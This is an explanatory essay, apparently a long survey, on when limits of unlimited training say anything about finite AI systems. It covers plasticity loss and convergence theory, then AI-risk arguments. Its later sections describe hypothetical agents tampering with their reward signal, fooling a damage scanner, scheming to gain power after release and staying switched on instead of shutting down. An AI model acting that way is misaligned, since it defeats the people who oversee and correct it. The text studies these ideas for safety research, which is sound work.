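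Abel and colleagues prove that choosing a different set can nearly always make a continual problem non-continual. They argue that the choice is not arbitrary in practice, because developers have the resources for only certain networks and learning methods. *Position* (2026) applies the definition to deployed systems and argues that they should keep learning from feedback they receive in use, instead of having their policy fixed at release.

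### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A system can follow a moving optimum only if it can still learn. Proposals to keep AI systems safe through continued training also assume that the systems can still learn. Neural networks can lose this ability as training goes on, which is called loss of plasticity. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, tested this by training a network on a long series of tasks. Each task was to tell apart two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such as cats and houses, and the tasks did not get harder on average. The network classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did little better than a linear network at some step sizes and worse at others.

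In another experiment, they added the classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small images, five at a time and kept training on the old classes. At first the network did better than one trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it fell behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

Dohare and co-authors used proximal policy optimisation to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk. When they changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, the robot did worse after each change. It also failed when the friction stayed the same. Its reward rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. Most units in its network had become nearly inactive. Longer training therefore took this policy further from the optimum, even though the task had not changed.

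Weight decay reduced the loss of plasticity in many of these experiments. Continual backpropagation, which resets a small fraction of little-used units to random values at each step, worked better. Adam and some other popular techniques made the problem worse.

Language models show a much milder effect. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting those that represent tokens. The models learned eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then went through the same cycle again. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell. The 314-million-parameter model at first became more than 1.5% better at this. But every model eventually got worse, and smaller models did so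 earlier. The researchers fitted the onset, counted in 5-billion-token tasks, with

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters. Doubling the size of the model therefore delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts an onset at 1.8 trillion tokens for a billion parameters and about 9 trillion for 7 billion. Llama 3.1 8B trained on 15 trillion tokens, which would put it well past its predicted onset, but this extrapolates to a model roughly 25 times larger than any in the experiment.

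Some evidence from larger models fits the formula. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that long pre-training can make models harder to adapt afterwards. According to Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, this effect appeared in models with a billion parameters after more than 2 trillion tokens, but not consistently in models with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion. Those models trained on a fixed mixture of text rather than a changing sequence. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained three of their own small models on a fixed mixture of the eight languages, and all three eventually lost plasticity.

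Nobody has identified a single cause of plasticity loss. In a model with 53 million parameters, more than 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive. A model with 12 million parameters lost more plasticity, but its share of nearly inactive units did not rise after the fifth cycle. Neither weight growth nor changes in the attention layers consistently matched the decline in plasticity.

Remedies that work for image classifiers do not always work for language models. *FIRE* (2026) found that resetting all the weights performed poorly in continued pre-training of language models, because it also discards what the model has learned. The paper proposes a gentler form of reinitialisation. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) examines models that were fine-tuned too much on example answers before reinforcement learning. Their gradients are large but produce little useful change in the weights.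 The paper proposes merging the model with its earlier base version and resetting selected neurons.

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that stronger weight decay during pre-training led to larger gains from later fine-tuning. According to Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, this held even though the pre-training loss was higher. A developer who picks the model with the lowest pre-training loss may therefore pick one that gains less from fine-tuning.

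## When a limit tells us something about a finite system

Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to train a warehouse robot, with a reward for every parcel that arrives undamaged. A theorem proves that the training method converges to the optimal policy, and the optimal policy never throws a parcel. The company concludes that its trained robot will not throw parcels. This is a limit argument, an inference from what unlimited training would produce to what an actual trained system is like. It needs four premises:

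1. The limit is well defined, so "unlimited training" has one particular result.
2. The company's training procedure meets the theorem's conditions.
3. The actual run came close to the limit.
4. The property of interest, here never throwing parcels, also holds for systems that are only close to the limit.

### Infinite in what, and in which order

The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner has objected that arguments that appeal to infinite data and time often leave the limit undefined. He asks which distribution the data comes from, whether data or time goes to infinity first, and whether the agent may stop or modify its own learning.

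The order can decide the result. Suppose the robot can meet $n$ equally likely situations and has to meet each one once to learn it. After $t$ random encounters, the expected share of situations it has not yet met is

$$\left(1-\frac1n\right)^t \approx e^{-t/n}$$

This share goes to 0 as $t$ grows with $n$ fixed, goes to 1 as $n$ grows with $t$ fixed, and stays near 37% as both grow with $t = n$. With $n = 10^{12}$ and $t = 10^9$, the robot has yet to meet 99.9% of the situations. Reducing that to 0.1% would take about 6.9 trillion encounters, nearly 7,000 times as many.

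Real networks generalise, so they don't need to encounter every situation in training. But the robot's behaviour in a new situation then depends on how its network generalises, and a limit in which it has already encountered every situation gives no information about that.

Physicists face the same choice of which limit to take first. A finite quantum system eventually returns to its initial configuration, so it never settles permanently. If the number of particles goes to infinity before time does, the system never returns and can decay to equilibrium. *Irreversibility, equilibrium and measurement in quantum mechanics* (2026) argues that this order is physically correct because it describes the long-run behaviour of a macroscopic number of interacting particles. The robot's situations outnumber its encounters a thousand to one, so the limit in which $n$ grows first describes the robot better.

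Turner's question about self-modification matters because a convergence theorem assumes that the updates continue. Suppose that at every step the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of taking an action that permanently blocks further updates. After a million steps, learning has ended in 63% of runs, and given unlimited time it ends in all of them. Each run is then left with the policy it had when its updates stopped. The runs stop at different stages, and most of the final policies may be far from the optimum.

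The choice of distribution has caused a dispute over how to define outer alignment. Alignment researchers use this term for, roughly, whether developers would want what their objective rewards, and inner alignment for whether the trained system pursues that objective. One proposed definition of outer alignment considers models that perform optimally after perfect training on infinite data, in order to set aside errors on unfamiliar inputs. A critic objected that infinite training data does not remove such errors if the system meets a different distribution in use. The definition's defender replied that "infinite data" includes the inputs the system receives once deployed.

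That still doesn't settle how much of the infinite data comes from training and how much from deployment. The critic's example was a system that predicts cancer from medical scans. With infinite data, identical scans would recur, some from patients with cancer and some from patients without. Suppose one such scan comes from a cancer patient 30% of the time in training and 60% of the time in deployment, and the system has to answer yes or no. The best answer is yes if 25% of the data comes from training, because the scan then comes from a cancer patient 52.5% of the time overall, but no if 98% does, because the overall share is then 30.6%.

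The defender also proposed counting only the inputs that the model actually receives. Another critic pointed out that those inputs form a finite set, so a table of memorised answers would score perfectly.

These problems are easily fixed by stating the distribution, the order of the limits and what the agent can change. Agarwal and colleagues do this in their policy gradient theorem, which assumes a finite set of states and actions and a reward that never changes. A limit is also easier to use in a definition than in a prediction. A definition can use an unreachable limit to distinguish one kind of failure from another, as long as nobody then treats the limit as a description of a trained model.

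### What an agent must do to be sure of converging

Many convergence theorems in reinforcement learning assume that the agent can recover from every mistake. The usual version of this assumption, ergodicity, is that the agent can reach every state from every other. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens without it.

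They consider agents that must succeed in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, without ever starting again. The value $V^\pi$ of a policy $\pi$ is its expected discounted future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $V^*$ is the best value obtainable from the same point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, with probability one,

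$$V^*(h_{<t}) - V^\pi(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

as $t$ grows, where $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened before step $t$. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average of this difference goes to zero.

Such an agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has tried some course of action nine times. Its experience so far is consistent with an environment that would give the maximum reward forever after a tenth try. If the agent never makes that try, it falls short of the optimum in that environment forever, which contradicts the guarantee. The same reasoning applies after any number of tries, so the agent must repeat every course of action infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps recurring.

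Some of those actions may be fatal. If each attempt destroys the agent with a probability of at least 1%, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability one, the agent is either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it permanently loses any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Their proof assumes that the true environment never offers near-maximal rewards forever, but they add that the conclusion holds for all existing asymptotically optimal agents without this assumption.

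A robot destroyed by a fall down a lift shaft can still satisfy the guarantee of asymptotic optimality, because the definition compares the agent with the best policy from its current position. If no policy can earn any reward from there, the agent is already doing as well as possible. Cohen and colleagues note that an agent in a trap "is (finally) acting optimally".

Exploring forever is not enough either if exploration becomes rare too quickly. Suppose an agent explores at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, and can see some feature of its environment only by exploring at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Over an infinite run, the expected number of times it explores at those steps is $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \cdots = 1$. In about 29% of runs, the agent never explores at any of them, so it never sees the feature.

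Agents that explore enough exist in theory. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that an agent called Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more, is strongly asymptotically optimal if its planning horizon is bounded. The paper leaves open whether any agent with an unbounded horizon can be.

An agent may have good reason to stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a safe action that always pays 1/2 and a second action that pays 0 until some unknown step, which may never come, and 1 from then on. The agent initially gives "never" a probability of one half, so trying the second action at the first step is worthwhile. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever pay falls to 1 in 103. With a discount factor of 0.9, another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, compared with 0.5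 for the safe action, so an agent that maximises expected reward stops trying. If the second action starts paying at step 1,000, the agent never finds out and earns half of what it could from then on.

The best defence of a limit argument here is that developers often train systems in settings where mistakes are reversible. A simulated robot that falls down a shaft starts again at the top, and a language model that fails a mathematics problem moves on to the next one. Developers can also often rule out most environments in advance, so their agents do not have to try everything. The theorem's conditions may hold in these settings, but the theorem describes behaviour in the simulator, and developers need a separate argument to extend the result to the real warehouse.

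A guarantee can also promise something weaker than optimality. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero. In a simple simulated environment with traps, it outperformed both its weak mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. Mentee's safety depends on whether the mentor avoids dangerous actions.

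### Any beginning is compatible with the limit

Suppose a learning method converges from every starting point. If we make it act at random for the first billion steps and then continue as usual, the new method also converges. A convergence theorem alone therefore does not restrict what a system does in its first billion steps.

Philosophers know this problem from Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove induction reliable, but argued that it is at least as good as any alternative. In one version of his argument, if the frequency of an event approaches some limit, someone who always projects the frequency observed so far will eventually come as close to that limit as they like.

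Critics replied that after any finite number of observations, the observed frequency may still be as far from the limit as possible. Suppose a machine prints a million 1s and then only 0s. After a million observations, the frequency of 1s is 100%, but its limit is 0%. The observed frequency falls to 1% only after 100 million observations. Many other rules also reach the limit, including "guess 50% for the first billion observations, then use the observed frequency". Reichenbach's argument gives no reason to think that any one of these rules does better than the others within a human lifetime.

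Briesen argues in *In Defence of Science* that the most serious objection to Reichenbach's approach has two workable answers. Other defenders have replaced the limit with a bound on regret. Suppose a forecaster can see the predictions of ten competing methods and weights each method by its past success. A standard result from machine learning guarantees that, over 10,000 predictions between 0 and 1, the forecaster's total absolute error exceeds that of the best method by at most about 107, or about 0.011 per prediction. Unlike Reichenbach's limit, this bound applies to a stated number of predictions.

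Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI is a more extreme example. It considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives each a prior probability, updates these probabilities on what it observes, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. The prior usually favours environments with short programs, but how short a program is depends on the programming language. For sequence prediction alone, the choice of language matters little in the long run, because the number of mistakes is bounded by a multiple of the length of the shortest program that produces the sequence. But if that program has 10,000 bits in the chosen language, the bound is no use for the first few thousand predictions.

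When the agent also acts, the effect of a bad prior can last forever. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed a "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy $\pi$, such a prior gives high probability to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows $\pi$ but gives no reward forever after a single deviation. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, this environment makes the same predictions as the ordinary mixture of environments, so the agent never sees evidence against it.

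With a threshold of $\varepsilon$, the agent gives the punishing environment a probability of at least $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ while it obeys. Deviating is therefore worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 0.0099, so the agent follows $\pi$ whenever it expects $\pi$ to earn more than 0.01, on a scale that runs up to 1. If $\pi$ predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and the others wrongly, AIXI does the same and performs worse than a coin toss. Leike and Hutter also prove that, for an agent that maximizes reward over only its first $m$ steps, every policy is uniquely optimal under some such prior. We therefore can't infer anything about an AIXI's first $m$ actions unless we know its prior.

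Leike and Hutter call the programming languages behind these priors unnatural, and nobody would choose one deliberately. They also note that the Bayesian policy does converge to the optimum if the agent can recover from every mistake, the environment has a suitable finite-state form and the agent looks further and further ahead. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that better exploration reduces the problem in other cases. One example is Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true. However, Cohen and colleagues prove that this kind of exploration leads to destruction or incapacity if the environment contains traps.

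People rarely argue from a limit alone. They also believe that training has run long enough. They may be right, but they need a convergence rate or a measurement to support that belief. The slow cases described earlier show why a large number of steps is not enough evidence.

### Which properties survive a small distance

Suppose the robot's training succeeded, and its average reward is within 0.01 per parcel of the optimum. If throwing a parcel always earns at least 1 unit less reward than the best action, the robot can throw at most 1% of its parcels. This conclusion follows from the measured shortfall alone. But in a warehouse that handles 100,000 parcels a day, the robot could still throw 1,000 of them, and those could all be of one kind, such as round parcels.

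"Never throws a parcel" is a much stronger property, and it may hold only at the limit. A softmax policy gives every action positive probability after any finite amount of training. If it chooses correctly with probability 99.9% at each step, it has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 1,000 independent steps.

Two systems can have nearly equal losses and behave very differently on rare inputs. Suppose two language models differ on only one token in a million. The first is almost certain of the right continuation there, and the second gives it a probability of 1%. The second model's average loss is about 0.0000046 higher. Kaplan and colleagues found differences thousands of times as large between runs that differed only in their random seed, so nobody comparing losses would notice this one. The unusual input could still become common if a user found it and submitted it repeatedly.

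Discounted reward permits an even larger difference. Leike and Hutter use the fact that if two policies agree for the first $k$ steps, their values differ by at most the share of the total discount weight that falls after step $k$. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $k = 1{,}000$, that share is about 0.00004. A policy could therefore take the optimal policy's first 1,000 actions from a table and then repeat one arbitrary action forever. Its value, measured from the start, would be almost optimal, even though it ignores its surroundings after step 1,000.

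Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, explains why properties can fail to carry over. He distinguishes an approximation, which is an inexact description of a system, from an idealisation, which is a second system, real or fictitious, with some properties similar to those of the first. For example, $gt$ is an approximation of a falling stone's speed when air resistance is small. A stone falling in a vacuum is an idealisation, and its speed is exactly $gt$.

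Taking a limit always risks confusing the two, because the properties of finite systems may approach a value that the infinite system doesn't have. Norton illustrates this with the ratio of surface area to volume for three growing shapes:

| Growing shape | Ratio approaches | Ratio of the infinite shape |
|---|---|---|
| Capsule of radius 1, stretched longer | 2 | 2 (an infinite cylinder) |
| Sphere with a growing radius | 0 | no infinite sphere exists |
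| Sphere of radius 1, stretched into an ellipsoid | $3\pi/4$, or about 2.36 | 2 (an infinite cylinder) |

The ellipsoid and the capsule become the same infinite cylinder, but their ratios approach different values. Inferring a long ellipsoid's ratio from the cylinder would give an error of 15%, and making the ellipsoid longer would not fix it.

Training has similar cases. The weights of a classifier on separable data grow forever, so there is no infinitely trained set of weights, just as there is no infinite sphere. The direction of the weights does have a limit. The softmax policy resembles the ellipsoid. Suppose its chance of a mistake per step after $t$ training steps is $1/t$, and the company then uses it for $t$ steps. For large $t$, the chance of at least one mistake is about 63%, although the limiting policy never makes one.

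Norton finds the same problem in physics. An infinite chain of masses joined by springs can start moving spontaneously, which violates conservation of energy, but no finite chain can do this. He therefore recommends working with the values that finite systems approach, without assuming that an actual infinite system has the same properties.

### What limits can support

A limit can show what no run could achieve. If the best possible policy earns 90 units of reward on average, no finite run can produce one that averages 100 in the same environment. A limit can also reveal a bad objective. For example, the shop's screen would still show 10 minutes instead of the true 8 after unlimited reports.

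A finite run can still end with a good reading. On the original three reports, a run that starts at $u = 0.5$ climbs towards 12 minutes and passes 8 on the way, so a developer who happened to stop it at 8 would get the intended answer.

Limits can also indicate the direction of training. In the two-action example, every exact update raises the probability of the rewarded action, so the limit gives the correct direction even for a short run. But this needs to be checked for the stage of training in question. In the problem Li and colleagues constructed, updates lower the probability of the best action for a long time before they raise it.

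The strongest use of a limit is as a close approximation, when finite systems already show the behaviour at realistic sizes. Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, defends this use for phase transitions, such as boiling. In the standard theory, only an infinite system has a perfectly sharp transition. He argues that a weaker but still striking version appears in finite systems, and that this version is the physically real one. *Confusions over Reduction and Emergence* agrees that the behaviour appears before the limit is reached. A litre of water has about $3 \times 10^{25}$ molecules, so its transition is sharp enough for any practical purpose.

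Palacios (2018), in *Had We But World Enough, and Time... But We Don't!*, accepts this justification for infinite size but finds infinite time harder to defend. Even if the limiting behaviour would appear after a finite time, that time may be far longer than is realistic. She concludes that justifying a limit must involve the rate of convergence, and that Butterfield's principle needs revising to include it. Training theory uses both kinds of limit, letting network width or training time go to infinity.

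A very small network shows how a rate can justify the limit of infinite width. It has $m$ neurons, a single input fixed at 1, and the output

$$f = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m a_i b_i$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two weights of neuron $i$. Each weight starts at 1 or −1, with signs that make the output zero. The infinite-width theory predicts that the neural tangent kernel, here the single number $\frac1m\sum(a_i^2+b_i^2)$, stays at its starting value of 2. For gradient descent with infinitely small steps, one can solve the equations exactly, and the kernel turns out to be $2\sqrt{1+f^2/m}$. If training raises the output to 10, the kernel changes as follows:

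| Width | Kernel after training | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.63 | 232% |
| 100 | 2.83 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 2.01 | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0001 | 0.005% |

The error shrinks in proportion to $1/m$ once the network is wide, so a developer can calculate what width is enough for a given accuracy.

The order of limits matters here too. With the loss $e^{-f}$, the output grows forever, so the kernel at any fixed width eventually changes without bound, but if the width goes to infinity first, the kernel never changes. At a width of 100, the kernel rises by 41% in about 8,000 time units. At a width of 10,000, the same rise takes about $10^{43}$ time units, so the infinitely wide network is the right description of any feasible run at that width.

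This network has one training example and no activation function, so its numbers do not apply to realistic networks. Roy and Chakraborty's measurements, described earlier, are more relevant. They support the theory's prediction that training loss falls, even at widths far below those the proof requires, but they do not justify treating practical networks as infinitely wide in every respect. Networks of ordinary width learn new features, so a conclusion that depends on fixed features would be wrong for them even if the theory predicted their loss correctly.

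## What has been concluded about AI behaviour from converged training

People who study AI risk use limit arguments like the warehouse company's to predict which goals advanced systems will pursue, and usually reach less reassuring conclusions. The best-known prediction is that sufficiently thorough training with rewards produces a system that pursues reward, or some other single goal, above everything else.

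### From diverse training to a single goal

*In defense of wrapper minds* gives the general argument that converged training produces a "wrapper-mind", a general problem-solver attached to one fixed goal. Suppose training corrects an agent whenever it scores badly on some reward function $R$. In a narrow setting, the agent can do well without pursuing $R$, as a pocket calculator does. In a richer one, a collection of habits and partial goals may be enough. But if training keeps putting the agent into new kinds of situation, every substitute for $R$ eventually earns a low reward somewhere, and training corrects it. The only agent that needs no more correction is one that works out what $R$ requires in each new situation and does it.

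The essay then argues that such an agent would pursue nothing else. In some situations resources are scarce, so effort spent on any other goal reduces reward. Training removes these other goals, and removes them faster the more they reduce reward.

In the discussion that followed, the essay's author said that fully diverse training, continued until the loss is zero, would produce an agent that pursues $R$ in every situation. The author accepted that real training only approximates this and may stop partway, so the prediction is mainly about the direction in which training pushes the agent.

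Even if training changes the policy in the right direction, it can do so very slowly. Suppose a scanner records each of the warehouse robot's parcels as damaged or undamaged, and the robot's reward depends on the record. In one training episode out of 10,000, the robot can earn the reward only by fooling the scanner. A robot that pursues good scanner records earns more in that episode than one that pursues undamaged parcels, and the same in all the others. If the policy initially pursues good records 1% of the time, and training adjusts this share as in the earlier two-action example, the share takes about 540,000 time units to reach one half. It would take 54 time units if the two motives led to different rewards in every episode.

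Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They consider an advanced agent that learns its goal from the rewards it receives and plans accordingly. When people send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them. No observation can refute this, so the agent has an incentive to take control of how its reward is sent.

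For example, the robot might consider two hypotheses: that it earns reward for undamaged parcels, or that it earns reward for scanner records. If it gives the second a probability of 1%, a million honest deliveries leave that probability unchanged, because both hypotheses predict the same rewards. Suppose honest work earns 0.9 per step, and tampering would earn 1 per step forever under the second hypothesis and nothing under the first. With a discount factor of 0.999, a successful attempt is worth an extra 100 in total. One attempt therefore has an expected gain of 1 (1% of 100) and an expected loss of 0.89 (99% of 0.9), so a robot that maximises expected reward tries it. The attempt succeeds because the scanner does determine the reward.

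In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for The Conversation, the same researchers conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. Their argument assumes an agent that chooses actions by how much reward it expects from them, whether or not its training has converged. Hutter's AIXI is such an agent by definition, but whether training turns a neural network into one is disputed.

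### Reward as the cause of an update

Alex Turner argues that training on reward does not generally produce agents that pursue reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. His argument concerns policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the environment.

Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press triggers an update. The update strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If none of those computations involved the button, the update creates no particular desire to have it pressed. The robot may later learn how the button works and still care only about rubbish.

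Turner also argues that convergence theorems do not apply to such agents because their training does not meet the theorems' conditions. The theorems require an agent to keep trying every action, and a capable agent in the real world would soon destroy itself that way. Cohen, Catt and Hutter's result on asymptotically optimal agents implies much the same.

A separate objection is that even if training reaches the optimum, optimal behaviour in training doesn't determine the agent's goal, because selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. Suppose a robot earns reward only by reaching the exit, and the exit is the only red object in every training building. Training then favours reaching red objects as strongly as reaching the exit. Turner adds that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes without making that their main aim.

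One critic replied that reward and the intended task do differ in ordinary training, because hardly any reward signal is perfect. When they differ, a policy that picks the actions it expects to be rewarded gets more reward than one that tries to do the task, so gradient descent should favour it. The critic agreed that gradient descent does not find optimal policies, but saw no reason why it would miss this particular improvement. The scanner example supports both sides, because the advantage is real but how much it matters depends on how often the two motives lead to different rewards and how long training lasts.

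Whether a system pursues reward also depends on the algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A system that searches ahead for the actions with the highest predicted reward pursues reward in a straightforward sense. Turner qualified his own position in 2025, writing that he had overlooked the effect of pre-training, which can give a language model thoughts about reward before reward training starts. Updates can then strengthen those thoughts, and he considers the question empirical.

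Critics of the wrapper-mind argument mainly object to its choice of limit. If "diverse enough" means "diverse enough to produce an agent that pursues $R$", the conclusion is true by definition and no experiment could count against it. If it means something measurable, training might need a trillion episodes to be diverse enough, which no run will reach. More training situations also give the agent more information about $R$, but it may use that information to improve its beliefs without changing its goals.

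They also point out that training would leave an agent unchanged if its habits earned the highest reward in every training situation, even if it did not pursue $R$. And the existence of a stationary point does not show that training leads to it. The shop's run from $u = -0.5$, for example, stalled far from the global minimum.

The essay's author replied that, with enough diversity, the necessary habits would not fit into the agent's limited memory, so it would need machinery for inventing new ones, and training would push that machinery towards serving $R$. The critics agreed that the agent would need such machinery but rejected the conclusion, because the agent could use it for whatever goals it already had, as people use their ability to plan.

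Part of this dispute is about the word "reward". Turner denies that agents will mainly want the reward signal, and the essay does not predict that they will. Its example is an agent trained to find cheese in mazes, which in an experiment learned to pursue something that usually accompanied the cheese. With enough diversity, the essay's author expects such an agent to pursue the cheese itself, not the signal that it has found some. This prediction is compatible with Turner's claim.

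### Motives that earn the same reward

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) starts from the fact that very different motives can lead to the same reward. In this model, a motive gains influence over an AI's behaviour to the extent that acting on it causes training to strengthen it.

Their main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. Some of the tests are wrong, so the agent can earn more by passing them than by writing correct code. Three kinds of motive lead to the highest reward:

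| Kind of motive | Why it earns full reward | Likely behaviour after release |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The agent wants the reward itself | Probably keeps doing whatever would earn reward |
| Scheming | The agent has a long-term goal and needs to be released to pursue it | Tries to gain lasting power |
| A mixture of drives | The agent wants to pass tests, including wrong ones, and to please the reward model | Depends on the drives, and may resemble its behaviour in training |

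For the first row, Mallen and Shlegeris use a wider category, "fitness-seekers", which also includes agents that want influence after release for its own sake.

The table omits the motive the developers intended, which is to write the code the user wants. If 2% of the tests are wrong, an agent with this motive passes 98% of them, while agents with the three motives in the table pass all of them. Perfect training would therefore remove the intended motive unless the developers fixed the tests. It would not determine which of the other three motives the agent has, which is the property that matters, because all three earn the same reward.

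Which motive an AI ends up with then depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors. Pre-training on human text may favour familiar human motives. A single general motive might take fewer weights to store than many specific ones, which would favour reward-seeking and scheming. Nearly all of the many possible long-term goals could lead to scheming, which might also favour it. A commenter objected that counting goals proves nothing unless we know which ones neural networks tend to learn. Habits take less computation than working out each time how to earn reward, which would favour the mixture of drives.

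Mallen and Shlegeris compare the model to Bayesian updating, in which evidence multiplies the odds of each hypothesis. The next table applies this to invented starting probabilities. Training multiplies the odds of the three fully rewarded motives against the intended one by the same factor:

| Factor | Intended motive | Mixture of drives | Reward-seeking | Scheming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no training) | 90% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
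| 10 | 47% | 47% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 8% | 83% | 8% | 0.9% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 90% | 9% | 1% |

The ratio among the last three columns never changes. The intended motive disappears only in the limit, and at a factor of 10 it is still as likely as the mixture of drives. Mallen and Shlegeris expect even dangerously capable systems to stop short of the limit, because nobody will have optimised their behaviour arbitrarily hard. Current models hardly behave optimally, and their behaviour reflects pre-training even after reward training. A motive that earns slightly less reward can therefore survive.

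Testing a model before release also changes which motives succeed. Developers can, for example, credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful. An agent that wants only reward accepts and reveals itself, while a schemer may refuse because it wants to be released. Testing therefore removes some bad motives, but it can also favour schemers if developers can't recognise them.

Mallen and Shlegeris say their model would be of little help if what an AI learns late in training depends heavily on what it learned earlier. In May 2026 Mallen added that the model leaves out how an AI's motives might change when the AI reflects on them, which he thinks could be the main influence. He also expects AI systems that share memories and messages to influence one another's motives, much as people do through culture.

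### How the variety of tasks could favour reward-seeking

A toy model published in March 2026 describes when reward training would produce a reward-seeker, loosely defined as a model that habitually reasons about how to earn reward and acts on that reasoning. Even unlimited training need not produce one, because a lookup table of good actions would earn just as much reward in the training environments. The toy model therefore describes how training proceeds, rather than only where it could end.

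In each environment, the expected reward is

$$p\,s + (1-p)\,\ell$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model reasons about reward in a given attempt. It earns $s$ on average when it does and $\ell$ when it does not. The outcome depends on four things:

- The starting propensity is the value of $p$ before training.
- The skill gap, $s - \ell$, is how much reasoning about reward helps.
- Learnability is how fast each way of working improves with practice.
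- Transfer is how much an update in one environment changes behaviour in the others.

Training raises $p$ while the skill gap is positive. Meanwhile the model practises the tasks directly, which raises $\ell$ and can close the gap before $p$ has grown much. Reward-seeking becomes dominant if $p$ grows large before the gap closes.

The number of environments can determine whether $p$ grows faster than each $\ell$. If skill at one task hardly helps with another, each $\ell$ rises at the same speed however many environments there are. But if the habit of reasoning about reward carries over between environments, every environment adds to the growth of $p$.

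A simplified version of the race shows the size of this effect. Suppose the skill gap is 0.5 for 100 time units and then closes. Updates to $p$ transfer fully, while skill at individual tasks does not transfer. The following numbers of environments are enough for $p$ to reach one half before the gap closes:

| Starting propensity | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3 |
| 0.1% | 21 |
| 0.01% | 201 |

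With a single environment, a model that starts at 1% ends at only about 2%. If skill at individual tasks also transferred fully, the gap would close faster in proportion to the number of environments, and adding more environments would make no difference.

In the 2026 model, the skills can change gradually, but the same pattern holds. The less often a model reasons about reward at the start, the more environments it takes for reward-seeking to prevail. The pattern also appeared in simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differed in difficulty and in how closely they resembled one another. Reward-seeking became more common as the number of environments grew, provided that reasoning about reward helped on average and transferred at least as well as the direct skills.

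This claim is more useful than the wrapper-mind argument's claim about diversity, because it specifies how the amount of diversity required depends on quantities that researchers could measure. But nobody has tested the toy model on real training runs. Its author thinks existing runs are too complicated for a test and proposes starting with small language models in which researchers can measure or even set each quantity. The model also makes strong simplifications. It sorts every attempt into one of two types, adds up the effects of different environments, and assumes that skills learned without reasoning about reward do not help in attempts that use such reasoning.

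Reward-seeking does occur. The author reports that reasoning about reward has emerged without anyone deliberately training for it, but this does not show that varied tasks caused it. A commenter on the model noted that arithmetic also transfers to many environments and is unrelated to reward-seeking, so training on varied tasks may strengthen general skills instead.

### Power-seeking in optimal and trained agents

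Another prediction is that AI systems will try to stay switched on and keep their options open, whatever their goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proves a version of this for optimal policies.

Suppose the robot can shut down now, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose later among three others. Any four different rewards can be assigned to these four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutting down has the highest reward in 6 of them, so the optimal robot stays on in the other 18, or 75% of cases. If staying on led to 99 outcomes, the optimal robot would stay on in 99% of cases.

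The proof concerns optimal policies in environments the agent can observe completely. A footnote adds the assumption that the reward function reasonably describes what a trained agent wants. Turner and co-authors say this is roughly true in chess with a reward only for winning, but not in other cases. Turner later wrote that the paper strongly makes a mistake he had come to criticise, that of treating reward as what a trained agent pursues.

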